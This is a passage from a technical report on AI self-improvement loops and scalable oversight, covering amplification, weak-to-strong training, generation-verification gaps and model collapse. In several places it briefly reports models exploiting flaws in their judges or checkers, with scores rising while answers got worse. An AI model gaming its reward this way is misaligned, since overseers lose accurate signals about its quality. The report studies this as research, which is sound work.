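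These limits apply to a single model, and a model trained on the results of longer thinking might reach a higher score before leveling off. Models have generally become able to make use of more tokens. Long solutions are also getting much cheaper to produce. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard collection of tests falls by a factor of 73 a year. Other ways of averaging the same data give factors from 27 to 32,000, so only the direction is reliable. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the conditions for the loop exist, but the data can't show whether any company is running it.

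A weak model may also gain least from longer thinking on the tasks where it most needs to improve. On a scientific programming test, the larger of two OpenAI models gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller one, though the smaller model gained more on a different test. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that larger models benefit more on harder tasks, but two models are too few to establish this.

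Longer thinking also does not solve the original problem for tasks without an answer key. In iterated amplification, the planner decides how to weigh the parts of the question, but a model that reasons alone decides this itself. A labeler who sees only the final recommendation may not be able to tell whether the model weighed them well.

### Do hard questions split into parts people can judge?

Amplification depends on splitting questions into parts that a person can judge separately and then recombine. Ought's film reviews show how this can fail. A critic might spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word, and no short quotation would convey the effect. Wu and colleagues consider it an open question how many natural tasks can be split.

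Christiano and colleagues reply that splitting a task doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, their combined answer is still a better training target than a single copy's. The copies can also work one after another, so the task doesn't have to be one that many workers can do at once. Companies regularly do things that no single employee could, despite office politics and conflicting interests. Copies trained only to answer questions should not have those problems.

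The comparison with companies is weaker than it looks, because employees usually know what the project is for and can ask a colleague when something seems odd, while workers in strict factored cognition have neither advantage. Even the relay players, who saw the whole problem, lost track of it.

On the other hand, failures by human volunteers are limited evidence about models. A person may need ten minutes to read ten pages of notes, while a model can read them in seconds. Models can therefore work on much bigger parts, so the task needs fewer divisions and less context is lost. But bigger parts are harder for a person to check. A planner can easily verify what one tram line cost, but not a model's forecast of how half a million people will travel to work. Checking these bigger parts is probably the main difficulty in applying the method to real work, and none of these experiments measures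 it.

The new model doesn't have to split the question and may learn to answer it as a whole, which can make it much faster than the process it learned from. But it trains on the answers that splitting produced, so it doesn't recover anything they left out.

### Small errors in a long chain

If an answer depends on 100 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that every step is right is

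$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

so 63% of such answers contain at least one mistake. Checking each step helps a great deal when the checks are independent. If three judges, each wrong 1% of the time, vote on every step, the majority is wrong only 0.03% of the time, and 97% of the chains are error-free.

Three copies of one model are a much poorer check. Suppose a third of each copy's errors are shared by all three. The majority is then wrong on about 0.35% of steps, and only 71% of the chains are error-free.

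The damage a mistake does depends on how the steps fit together. If the planner averages ten estimates of construction costs, one bad estimate shifts the result only slightly. In a computer program, one bad line can break the whole program, as probably happened to the relay team of 41.

Judges who reject an argument whenever one step looks weak will also reject sound arguments. If they pass a sound step 80% of the time, only 41% of sound four-step arguments pass. In Ought's experiment, 42% of true claims passed at the best settings, so fairly ordinary disagreement between judges may have been enough to reject most of them.

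The 2018 experiments give some reason for optimism. When the model used its answers to easier questions to answer harder ones, the combined answers were only slightly less accurate than the answers they relied on, and the errors didn't grow out of control. This may be because the model kept practising the easier questions as it moved on to harder ones. The researchers could measure the errors because they knew the right answers, but with a transport plan, errors could accumulate for several rounds before anyone noticed.

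### Does the new model learn what the person wanted?

Even if the person and the copies produce good answers together, the new model may learn the wrong rule from them. Suppose the planner prefers the cheaper tram line in 95% of the training examples. A model that always recommends the cheaper line will match her choice in 95% of them without learning how she weighs noise, reliability or access for disabled passengers. In the next round, the planner will rely on copies of this model.

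More varied examples make such a shortcut less successful. The developer can also test for the shortcut by checking whether the new model agrees with the planner in cases where the planner preferred the more expensive line. For a more general test, the developer can repeat the slow process, with the planner and several copies, on 200 randomly chosen answers from the new model, which takes far less work than repeating it on every answer.

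The risk is greater if the developer trains with a reward instead of by imitation. Christiano and colleagues used imitation, but they expected that in many important applications developers would train the model to maximise a reward based on the combined judgements. The model could then exploit mistakes in those judgements, as in the rubric experiments, where scores rose while answers got worse. Supporters of amplification hope that a person helped by several copies will judge better than any single copy and will catch such exploitation. That is plausible for mistakes that more effort would reveal, but less so for blind spots that all the copies share.

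Training the new model to answer directly also removes useful evidence. In the layered book summaries, a labeler who found an odd sentence could trace it back to the passage that produced it. If a model outputs only the better tram line, the planner has nothing to trace. Keeping the earlier questions and answers for a sample of cases would preserve some of the ability to trace answers.

### Training a strong model on weak labels

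A different approach accepts that labelers will make mistakes and relies on the model to do better than its labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by replacing the human labeler with a small model. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those flawed labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. Their measure of success is the share of the gap between the small model and the best large one that the flawed labels recover:

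$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{trained on weak labels} - \text{weak labeler}}{\text{trained on correct labels} - \text{weak labeler}}$$

If the small model is right 60% of the time, the large model trained on its labels is right 75% of the time, and the large model trained on correct labels is right 90% of the time, the method has recovered half the gap.

Large models nearly always did better than the small models that had labeled their training data. Across 22 language tasks, training GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two. This is possible because the large model already knows a lot from pretraining, so the labels mostly have to show it which task to do.

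What a large model learns also depends on the kind of mistakes the labeler makes. If a labeler is right 80% of the time and the errors are random, a large model can't predict them and may learn the correct rule instead. But if the labeler is wrong whenever an answer is long and confident, the large model can learn that pattern too. Burns and colleagues found that their large models imitated some of the small models' errors, and that stopping training earlier would have improved the results. The largest models copied the errors less than smaller ones did.

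Rewarding the large model for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, improved results on the language tasks. With the weakest labeler and the largest model, this raised the share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method works if the model's confident beliefs are mostly right. If they are wrong, it makes the model harder to correct, which is worrying if people are using the labels to correct it.

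On chess puzzles, labels from the smallest models recovered almost nothing. Using a series of models, each labeling data for a slightly larger one, helped. But the technique gave only small improvements on language tasks and none at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

On this last task, which is closest to how developers train chatbots, weak labels usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Training the large model on the conversations first, without any ratings, raised that share by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary training on human feedback may work poorly for models much more capable than people. Their best results were on tasks with a definite answer, for which developers often have better sources of labels.

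The experiments may also make the problem look easier than it is. Large models are trained on vast amounts of human writing, so they may be better at imitating people's mistakes than at imitating a small model's. Many of the test questions had probably appeared in some form in the pretraining text, whereas a future model's pretraining text might contain no examples of its most advanced abilities. A test with image models partly answers the second concern, because weak labels recovered about 40% to 60% of the gap even when pretraining had included no labels.

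*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* later found that a strong model improves more from training on a weak labeler's labels when the model and the labeler know different things. This favours human labelers over a slightly older copy of the same model.

A developer can test the method with people before relying on it. Generalists could label 2,000 pairs of medical answers for about $6,700 at the earlier price, and physicians could label a few hundred other pairs as a test set. If a model trained on the generalists' labels agrees with the physicians much more often than the generalists do, it has learned to judge the answers better than its labelers can. If it agrees with the physicians no more often than the generalists do, buying more labels from the same generalists is unlikely to help.

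## Repeating the loop, and why gains usually shrink

In experiments with language models, the first round of the loop has usually produced most of the gain, and the third has often added almost nothing. A model that improves from 40% to 50% in the first round is therefore unlikely to reach 90% after five, as it would if every round added ten points.

### The gap between generating and checking

A model can improve by training on its own answers only if its checker can tell the better ones from the worse ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this with the generation–verification gap:

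$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy of the answers the checker keeps} - \text{accuracy of all answers}$$

In the earlier filtering example, 20% of the model's answers were right, compared with 69% of the answers the better checker kept, so the gap was 49 points. A new model that learned to imitate the kept answers perfectly would improve by that amount. If the gap is zero, the filter has removed right and wrong answers in equal proportion, and training on the rest doesn't change accuracy.

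Training itself closes the gap. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 50 are right, 30 contain mistakes its checker catches, and 20 contain mistakes its checker misses. The checker keeps 70 answers, and 50 of them, or 71%, are right. The next model learns to answer the same way and is right 71% of the time. But all its remaining mistakes are ones the checker misses, so the checker accepts every answer and the gap is zero. The loop has stalled, and the mistakes the checker misses have grown from 20% of the answers to 29%.

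Real loops stall less abruptly, because a checker catches most kinds of mistake some of the time. Song and colleagues repeated the loop with four Qwen models of 7 billion to 72 billion weights on school mathematics problems. Each model judged its own answers after writing out its reasoning. The gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds, about as fast for the largest model as for the smallest. When the 7-billion-weight model judged answers without reasoning first, the gap was nearly zero after one round.

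Accuracy can hide this. In the first round, the two smaller models improved by more than the gap because they also learned to put their answers in the format the test required. Learning the format helps only once, so a developer who projects later gains from the first round will overestimate them.

Some tasks have no gap to begin with. On trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model was right 41% of the time, but filtering its own answers improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. Checking who wrote a song requires knowing the same fact as answering the question. Even when checking is much easier than solving, as with small sudoku puzzles, the model still has to be able to check, and only the largest models benefited. One with 72 billion weights solved 9% of the puzzles, and 26% of the answers it kept after filtering were right, while a 7-billion-weight model from the same family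 gained nothing.

Models with more pretraining also had larger gaps relative to how much they could still improve, at least with the more reliable checking methods. A bigger model should therefore gain more from each round, but these experiments give no reason to expect that it will keep improving for more rounds.

### Equations for the slowdown

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turned this idea into a set of equations. Let *S* be the model's average uncertainty about an ordinary answer, and *V* its uncertainty about the answer it picks after checking several. Uncertainty here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer, so lower is better. The gap *G* = *S* − *V* drives both to improve:

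$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dV}{dt} = -\beta E, \qquad E \approx kG - b$$

The constants α and β describe how fast generating and checking improve, *E* is the push that the gap provides, and *k* and *b* convert the gap into that push. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap shrinks at a rate proportional to the push, which gives

$$G(t) = G_\infty + (G_0 - G_\infty)\, e^{-k(\alpha - \beta)t}$$

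where *G*₀ is the starting gap and *G*∞ = *b*/*k* is whatever gap remains at the end. In plain terms, every round closes the same fraction of what is left to close. If that fraction is a half and the first round gains 8 points, later rounds gain 4, 2 and 1, and the total never exceeds 16. Three rounds would already deliver 14 of them.

The total improvement in generating is (*G*₀ − *G*∞) × α/(α − β). Suppose the gap starts at 10 units and eventually closes completely. If checking never improves, generating gains 10 units and stops. If checking improves a third as fast as generating, checking gains 5 units and generating gains 15 before the gap closes. If the two improved equally fast, the gap would stay open and progress would continue at a steady pace. Sun and colleagues assume that generating improves faster, so their equations describe a stall but don't prove that one must happen.

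An exponential curve closely fitted the results of ten passes of training on Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, but many other curves that flatten out would also fit. A model can become more certain of a wrong answer. In this case, accuracy on one set of mathematics problems rose from 30% to 45%, but the model had trained on those problems.

Answers from outside can raise the limit if they are clearly better than the model's own. Sun and colleagues added some answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, and a small Llama model's final accuracy on the harder mathematics set rose from 49.2% to an average of 52.5%. The outside answers didn't help on easier problems, where the small model had already reached 88.7% and DeepSeek-V3 scored only 91.2%. It made little difference whether the outside answers came at the start, at the end or throughout.

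### Three rounds of logic puzzles

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026), mostly by researchers at Google, compared a model's own checking with true answers. It used puzzles about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. The model has to work out who is lying from what each person says. Every puzzle has one solution, and puzzles with more people are harder.

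Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion weights, wrote several answers to each puzzle and judged each answer several times. The researchers kept answers on which most judgements agreed, paired accepted answers with rejected ones, and trained the model to prefer the accepted ones. The training puzzles involved only two or three people, except in the last row of the table.

| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
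|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| One round, own checking | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| Two rounds, own checking | 74.2% | 46.9% | 20.3% | 43.3% |
| Three rounds, own checking | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| One round, true answers | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
| One round of own checking, then one with true answers | 82.4% | 58.6% | 30.2% | 53.2% |
| Two rounds with true answers, the second on 4–5 people | 84.2% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 53.3% |

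When the model did its own checking, it gained 9.7 points in the first round, 2.6 in the second and 0.8 in the third. Even the 0.8 is doubtful, because Qi and colleagues tried four levels of strictness in the third round and it comes from the best result, 44.1%. The other three levels gave scores between 40.4% and 42.6%, which are worse than the score after two rounds.

The highest score with true answers, 53.3%, is not quite a fair comparison, because that model also practised on harder puzzles. The row above it is a fairer comparison because it uses the same easy puzzles. After one round of its own checking, the model gained another 12.5 points from true answers to those puzzles, but only 2.6 from a second round of its own judgements. It could still learn a great deal from the easy puzzles, but its own checking limited how much it learned.

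That checking was poor. In one sample, the untrained 4B model accepted 26 of the 50 right answers and 21 of the 50 wrong ones, a ratio of only 1.2 in the earlier odds rule. Repeated judging can discard some doubtful answers, but it can't do much about mistakes the model makes every time.

The larger Gemma 3 12B improved almost as much from its own verdicts as from true answers when it could revise its work. It judged an answer, received its verdict as feedback and tried again. Each training pair consisted of an answer it had rejected and the revision it then accepted. One round of this training raised accuracy from 47.5% to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% for a round with true answers. Qi and colleagues describe this as 98.5% of the performance with true answers, but that figure includes the accuracy the model had before training. The gain from revision was about 87% of the gain from true answers.

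The same method took the 4B model only to 42.2% and left a 1B model's score unchanged. A 7B Qwen model rose from 17.3% to 19.4%, but it reached 30.6% with true answers. The 12B result is therefore a good reason to test revision on bigger models, but weak evidence that revision will work on them or that a second round would do as well as the first.

Gains were also smaller on more varied material. After training on 20,000 reasoning problems, including some with no checkable answer, the 4B model gained 1.6 points on one mathematics test and 2.9 on problems involving tables, but lost 0.2 on school arithmetic.

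### Exact checking with a small model

*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) tested a loop with a perfect checker, which should keep producing gains if poor checking is the only reason they shrink. ("Amplifies" in the title means what this report calls sharpening.) The model sees two examples of a change to a piece of text, such as "Ada Lovelace" becoming "A. Lovelace", and writes a short program that makes the change. A computer then checks the program by running it on examples the model hasn't seen. The computer can also create new tasks automatically by writing a random program, running it on names or dates, and asking the model to find a program that makes the same change.

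Strozzi trained a 4-billion-weight model in two rounds on its own correct programs, and ran the whole process four times. A task counted as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded.

| | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in the first round | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Average gain in the second round | 1.9 points | 2.8 points |
| Solved in 8 attempts, before and after training (one run) | 46.0%, 53.0% | 38.0%, 46.0% |
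| Solved in 64 attempts, before and after training (one run) | 68.0%, 61.5% | 57.5%, 52.5% |

In every run, the second round produced a smaller gain than the first on both sets of tasks. On the easier tasks, the second gain was too small to distinguish from zero, and one run got worse. Performance on the harder tasks still improved in all four runs.

Training also reduced how much the model gained from extra attempts. On the easier tasks, going from 8 attempts to 64 raised the starting model's score by 22 points but the trained model's by only 8.5, so the starting model overtook it. This happened in all four runs, on both sets of tasks. The model had learned to find its usual solutions more often and rarer ones less often.

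The training data, however, became more varied between rounds, with the average number of different correct programs per solved task rising from 2.8 to 4.1. A developer who tracks only the variety of the training set could therefore miss a loss of variety in the trained model.

A single training run is poor evidence that a loop is accelerating. In Strozzi's first run, the gains on harder tasks seemed to grow from 3.2 points to 3.9, even after averaging over six ways of choosing the examples. But the gains shrank, as they usually do, in three more runs, and also in the first run when Strozzi compared all four on the same examples.

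This is a small study by one researcher, with one model, one kind of task and only two rounds. The new tasks were random and didn't get harder as the model improved. The model also learned only by imitating programs it had already found, so nothing in the training pushed it towards solutions it had never produced. The results show that exact checking and an endless supply of tasks aren't enough to keep a loop going.

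### Sharpening or expansion

Strozzi's experiment showed the same crossover that Yue and colleagues found with reinforcement learning. In one of their runs, the solve rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts fell steadily.

A base model with hundreds of attempts may reach right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read its solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one solution was sound. They also found the same crossover in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. Making the trained model's choice of words more random didn't enable it to solve the problems that only the base model could solve.

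*ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite. According to Strozzi's summary, it trained a model for thousands of steps on a wide range of tasks. Training penalized the model for moving too far from a starting point, and *ProRL* reset that point so the model could keep changing. The trained model did better than the base model at every number of attempts, and it solved some problems that the base model always failed.

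A model that fails every attempt at a problem may still be able to solve it. A model that solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts has a 28% chance of failing all of 256 attempts. In Strozzi's data, the model scored zero on whole categories because they contained only three to five tasks each, and it solved 5% to 38% of similar tasks in a larger sample. ProRL gives graph colouring as an example of expansion, but *The Invisible Leash* found that a base model could solve every graph colouring puzzle given 2,048 attempts.

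However, testing with too few attempts can't easily explain why ProRL showed a gain at every number of attempts. If ProRL had only sharpened the model, its advantage should have disappeared as the number of attempts grew. Most plausibly, short training on a narrow set of problems mostly sharpens a model, while much longer training on varied problems can sometimes expand what it can solve. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained at a larger scale would eventually overtake the base model.

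For a developer, the distinction can matter less than the size of the gain. Raising a solve rate from 0.1% to 50% is extremely useful, even if the starting model would eventually have found the answer. Training also left plenty of sharpening undone. With each of six methods, the trained model's solve rate was still more than 40 percentage points below the share of problems the base model could solve in 256 attempts. A run can therefore level off long before the model reliably solves the problems that the base model could already solve with many attempts.

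### Restarting a stalled model

In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) took a model that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and got it to improve again. They started with Qwen3-8B and difficult mathematics problems. The hardest group contained problems that the original model had failed in all 32 attempts, although a model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would also fail all 32 about half the time.

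Wu and Raghunathan first trained a better checker. A model that can't find the flaw in a proof by itself can often find it by comparing the proof with a correct solution. They had the model write criticism with the reference solution in view, then used distillation to train a copy to produce the same kind of criticism without the solution.

The stalled model then trained with the new checker. It wrote a solution, received criticism, revised its work, and got a reward if the final answer matched the correct one. The table shows how often its first attempt was correct after this training, without the checker.

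| | Hardest problems | Other hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| After ordinary reinforcement learning had stalled | 10.7% | 36.7% |
| After practice with the checker | 14.7% | 47.7% |

The same amount of extra ordinary training gave no improvement. When the model could also revise its work with the checker's help for up to 20 rounds, its success rate on the hardest problems reached 27.3%, compared with 16.1% for the model given only extra ordinary training.

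About four-fifths of the improvement in first attempts came from practising revision rather than from the better checker. The model's average success rate across both groups rose from 23.7% to 29.8% when it practised with its own untrained criticism, and to 31.2% when it practised with the trained checker. The trained checker made more difference after 20 rounds of revision, when the average was 43.3% with it and 39.4% with untrained criticism.

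This loop depended on correct answers throughout, because they determined the reward even when the model wrote its own criticism. It also included only one extra round of training. But it shows that a model whose curve has flattened under one training method may still be able to learn more from the same training problems.

### Loops that ran much longer

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, started with random moves and improved over millions of games against itself until it was stronger than any earlier program. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, which usually led to a better choice than its network's first guess. The network then trained to predict the search's choice and the winner of the game. This is amplification followed by distillation, repeated many times. Each improvement in the network made the next search better, so for a long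 time searching kept finding better moves than the network's first guess.

The rules of Go also made checking exact. In *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, Chojecki (2025) argues that this is the main difference between Go systems and language models that judge their own work. In his mathematical framework, a loop improves when the useful signal from generating and checking is large enough compared with the noise in both. A model that checks as unreliably as it generates usually fails to meet this condition, so he advises developers to strengthen the checker first. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a loop can fail to meet it and still improve. The advice still fits the logic-puzzle results.

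Go also supplied new problems at the right difficulty. AlphaGo Zero played against a version of itself, so its opponent improved as it did and the games stayed close. Even the first games were useful, because one player still won when both moved at random. By contrast, a language model that wrote random proofs would almost never produce a correct one.

The value of the right difficulty is easy to calculate when a model learns from differences between attempts at the same problem. If it makes *n* attempts and its solve rate is *s*, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is

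$$1 - s^n - (1-s)^n$$

With a solve rate of 50%, sixteen attempts at a problem will almost certainly include both a success and a failure. At 10% or 90%, the chance is 81%, and at 1% or 99% it is only 15%. A fixed set of problems therefore becomes less useful as the model improves, even if the checker never makes a mistake. Generating the attempts takes as much computation as before, but most of them teach the model nothing.

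AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for mathematical proofs, met both conditions in a less artificial subject. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and trained on millions of problems of varying difficulty. During the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it also generated variations of the contest problems and trained on those. Training on easier variations can help the system solve a problem that is still too hard for it. People still had to supply much of the original mathematics, and a proof checker can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended.

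Language models can also set their own problems. Qi and colleagues describe *Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), in which a model proposes reasoning tasks based on code and then solves them. A program runs each task's code to check that the task makes sense and to find the right answer. The developer can reward the model for setting tasks that it solves only some of the time, so the tasks get harder as the model improves.

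*R-Zero* (2025) also has a model write its own questions, but treats the model's most common answer to each question as correct. This extends the method to problems that no program can check, but the most common answer can be wrong. Errors become more likely as the questions get harder, and the model then trains on them.

Problems that a model sets itself work best within the subject that the checker covers. Qi and colleagues found that a released Absolute Zero model solved 32.8% of a set of hard mathematics problems, while a model from the same Qwen family with ordinary training to follow instructions solved 49.7%. Absolute Zero started without that training, so the comparison doesn't show how much its loop added. But its self-set coding puzzles evidently didn't replace everything that the ordinary training supplied.

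Raising the difficulty in stages also helped when the checker was unreliable. In the logic-puzzle study, Gemma 3 4B reached 44.8% when it practised on puzzles with two or three people and then on puzzles with four or five, compared with 41.1% when all the puzzles were mixed from the start. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the stronger claim that an ordered sequence of problems can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

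### Recognising a stall and choosing what to change

A score can stay flat for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. If the checker accepts every confident answer, for example, giving the model harder problems won't help. Nor will a better checker help a model that already solves every problem it practises on.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Kept answers are no more accurate than all answers, and many are wrong | The checker misses the remaining mistakes | Add true answers, tests or specialist review, or train a better checker |
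| The checker's scores rise, but accuracy on unseen problems doesn't | The model is learning to satisfy the checker | Return to the best earlier version and replace the checker |
| Almost every attempt succeeds | The problems are too easy | Add harder problems |
| Almost every attempt fails | The problems are too hard | Add easier versions, or solutions from people or a stronger model |
| The solve rate rises, but pass@64 falls | The model is losing its rarer solutions | Give rare correct solutions more weight and bring back earlier data |
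| The same factual mistakes survive every round | The model lacks the facts | Add documents or labels from people who know them |
| Gains appear in one run and disappear in the next | The change is too small to measure | Use a larger test and repeat the training |

To measure the gap, people can label 500 randomly chosen answers and 500 answers that the checker kept. If 76% of the kept answers are right and 75% of the randomly chosen ones are, another round with that checker is unlikely to help. A test of this size will usually detect a gap of more than about six percentage points. For specialist work, the labels are expensive but much cheaper than several rounds of training that don't improve the model.

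A more direct test is to train for one round with true answers, as in the logic-puzzle study. The developer gets true answers for a sample of the practice problems, then trains two copies of the stalled model on that sample, one with the true answers and one with the usual checker. If only the copy trained with true answers improves, the checker is the bottleneck. If neither improves, the developer should look at the difficulty of the problems or the training method. For example, Wu and Raghunathan's stalled model was already training with true answers, and it needed a different kind of practice.

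Cheap changes to the checker are worth trying before the developer pays for more labels. Qi and colleagues found that judging each answer more times was usually a better use of computing than generating more answers. Song and colleagues tried keeping only answers that passed two different kinds of check. For one small model, the gap was 5.3 points with one check, 2.8 with the other, and 7.7 with both. Another pairing gave a slightly smaller gap than the better check alone, so the developer has to test each combination.

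If pass@64 is falling, the developer can also average the trained model's weights with those of an earlier version. Strozzi cites work in which this reduced the loss of variety. The earlier version is worth keeping anyway, because it may solve hard problems that the newer model no longer solves.

Detecting a small gain requires a large test. A score near 50% on 1,000 problems has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a single test of that size can't reliably distinguish a gain of 0.8 points from luck. The developer should measure the gain on problems that weren't used to choose the settings, and repeat the training at least a few times before paying for a longer run.

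## How errors and lost variety build up across rounds

A stalled loop produces a new model about as good as the last one. A loop can also make each new model less accurate or less varied than the one before. Researchers call the severe form of this decline model collapse.

### Refitting a bell curve

A simple example is a model of people's heights, which roughly follow a bell curve. The model consists of two numbers, the curve's centre and its variance, which measures how spread out the heights are. In each round, the developer draws 100 heights from the current curve, discards all older data and fits a new curve to those 100 heights.

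Let the current curve have centre μ and variance σ², and let x̄ be the average of *n* samples. The fitting program doesn't know μ, so it measures the spread around x̄ instead:

$$\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 = \sum (x_i - \mu)^2 - n(\bar{x} - \mu)^2$$

On average, the first term on the right is *n*σ². The second is σ², because the average of *n* samples has a variance of σ²/*n*. Dividing the difference by *n* gives

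$$\text{expected new variance} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2$$

With 100 samples per round, the expected variance falls by 1% each round. After 100 rounds, about 37% of it remains (0.99¹⁰⁰). Samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true average, so each round underestimates the spread, and the next round starts from that underestimate.

Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing by *n* − 1. The expected variance then stays constant, but Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) that the variance in any single run still shrinks towards zero. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and equal percentage rises and falls don't cancel. A 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 75% of the original variance. With the correction, a typical run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 rounds,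 while a few runs whose variance happened to grow keep the average constant.

This kind of collapse is slow when each round has many samples. With a million samples a round, the expected variance takes about 10,000 rounds to fall by 1%, which is more rounds than any developer runs.

A preference for typical outputs reduces variety much faster. Developers often set a model to favor its more probable answers, and a checker may keep the more conventional ones. If this removes 10% of the variance each round, only about 35% is left after ten rounds, however many samples the developer draws. In *ForTIFAI* (2025), biased sampling from a bell curve made the variance collapse quickly even with 10,000 samples a round.

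### Which cases disappear first

Suppose one in 100,000 of a model's answers mentions a rare drug reaction, and the developer draws 100,000 answers to train the next model. The expected number of mentions is one, but there is a 37% chance of getting none. If that happens and the new model is trained only on those answers, it and its successors will have no example of the reaction to learn from.

Suresh and colleagues found that the number of rounds it takes to lose a word grows roughly in proportion to how often the word appeared in the original data. Their formula gives these approximate survival chances for a very simple model that just copies word frequencies:

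| Appearances in the original data | Still present after 10 rounds | Still present after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 86% |

Rare cases disappear first, even when they are important. Mentions of a reaction that kills one patient in 100,000 disappear long before the usual advice about coughs, and so do minority dialects and unusual solutions to puzzles. An ordinary test may not reveal the loss because it includes so few rare cases. In Strozzi's program-writing experiment, the trained model did better with eight attempts and worse with 64, which looks like the start of the same process.

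### Replacing the old data or keeping it

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought the problem to wide attention in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, when a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, when its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. They attribute collapse to sampling error, models that are too simple to represent the data, and training methods that fail to find the best fit.

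Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then generated a 64-token continuation of each 64-token block of the articles, and these continuations became the training set for the next model. The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next word, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles cut perplexity from 115 to 34. Models trained on the continuations lost part of that improvement, but the decline was minor when each round included a random 10% of the original data. In one example, the fifth-generation model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with text about translations into more than 100 languages.

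The later models' text became more typical overall and lost rare content found in real text, but it also included strange passages that the first model would almost never have written.

The experiment was harsher than most real training. The text was unfiltered, and the models generated it with beam search, a method that looks for the most probable continuation and so favours typical text. The run that kept 10% of the data also used twice as many training passes, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of keeping old data.

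Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers don't normally throw their old data away. They trained small language models on simple children's stories, had each model write a new set of the same size, and trained the next model from scratch. Errors on unseen stories grew every round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones. Models still got worse, though more slowly, when the dataset grew just as large but left out the original stories.

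They also worked out the mathematics for straight-line fits to noisy data. If the first model has an error of *E*, then after *n* rounds the error is

$$\text{replacing: } nE \qquad\qquad \text{keeping: } E\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}E$$

After 100 rounds, the squared error is 100 times its starting size if the developer replaces the data each round, but only 1.63 times if the developer keeps it all. Round *i* supplies 1/*i* of the accumulated data, so its noise shifts the fit 1/*i* as much as it would with replacement and adds 1/*i*² as much to the squared error.

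I find keeping the old data a convincing answer to the worst predictions, but it has limits. It stops errors from growing without bound, but they still end up larger than the first model's, so the models don't improve. In image generators trained on faces, errors kept rising slowly even with the old data, and details such as glasses disappeared. The children's stories were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so that experiment didn't test how well the variety in human writing survives. Training also takes more computation each round, since the tenth round uses ten times as much data as the first.

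Other theoretical results are more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that such results come from regression models, which are far simpler than language models, and hold in the limit of unlimited data. These results are compatible with Kang and colleagues' finding that models trained faster on web text mixed with one-third rewritten text than on web text alone. A small share of harmful data can limit how much a model eventually improves without hurting it at the scale where developers work, and Kang's rewrites took their facts from human pages rather than from a model's memory.

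### Where checked training ends up

None of these loops had a checker. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied a loop in which a checker accepts or rejects each generated example according to what it takes to be true. Filtering removes noise, so the model can improve at first even if the checker is somewhat wrong. But over many rounds the model ends up at the checker's belief. If θ is the model's estimate, *c* is the checker's belief and there are plenty of samples, a simplified version of their result is

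$$\theta_{\text{next}} - c = \rho\,(\theta - c), \qquad 0 < \rho < 1$$

Each round moves the model part of the way to *c*, whether or not *c* is right. Suppose the correct dose of a drug is 100 mg, the model starts at 90 mg, and each round halves its distance to *c*.

| Model's estimate | Checker believes 100 | Checker believes 104 | Checker believes 115 |
|---|---|---|---|
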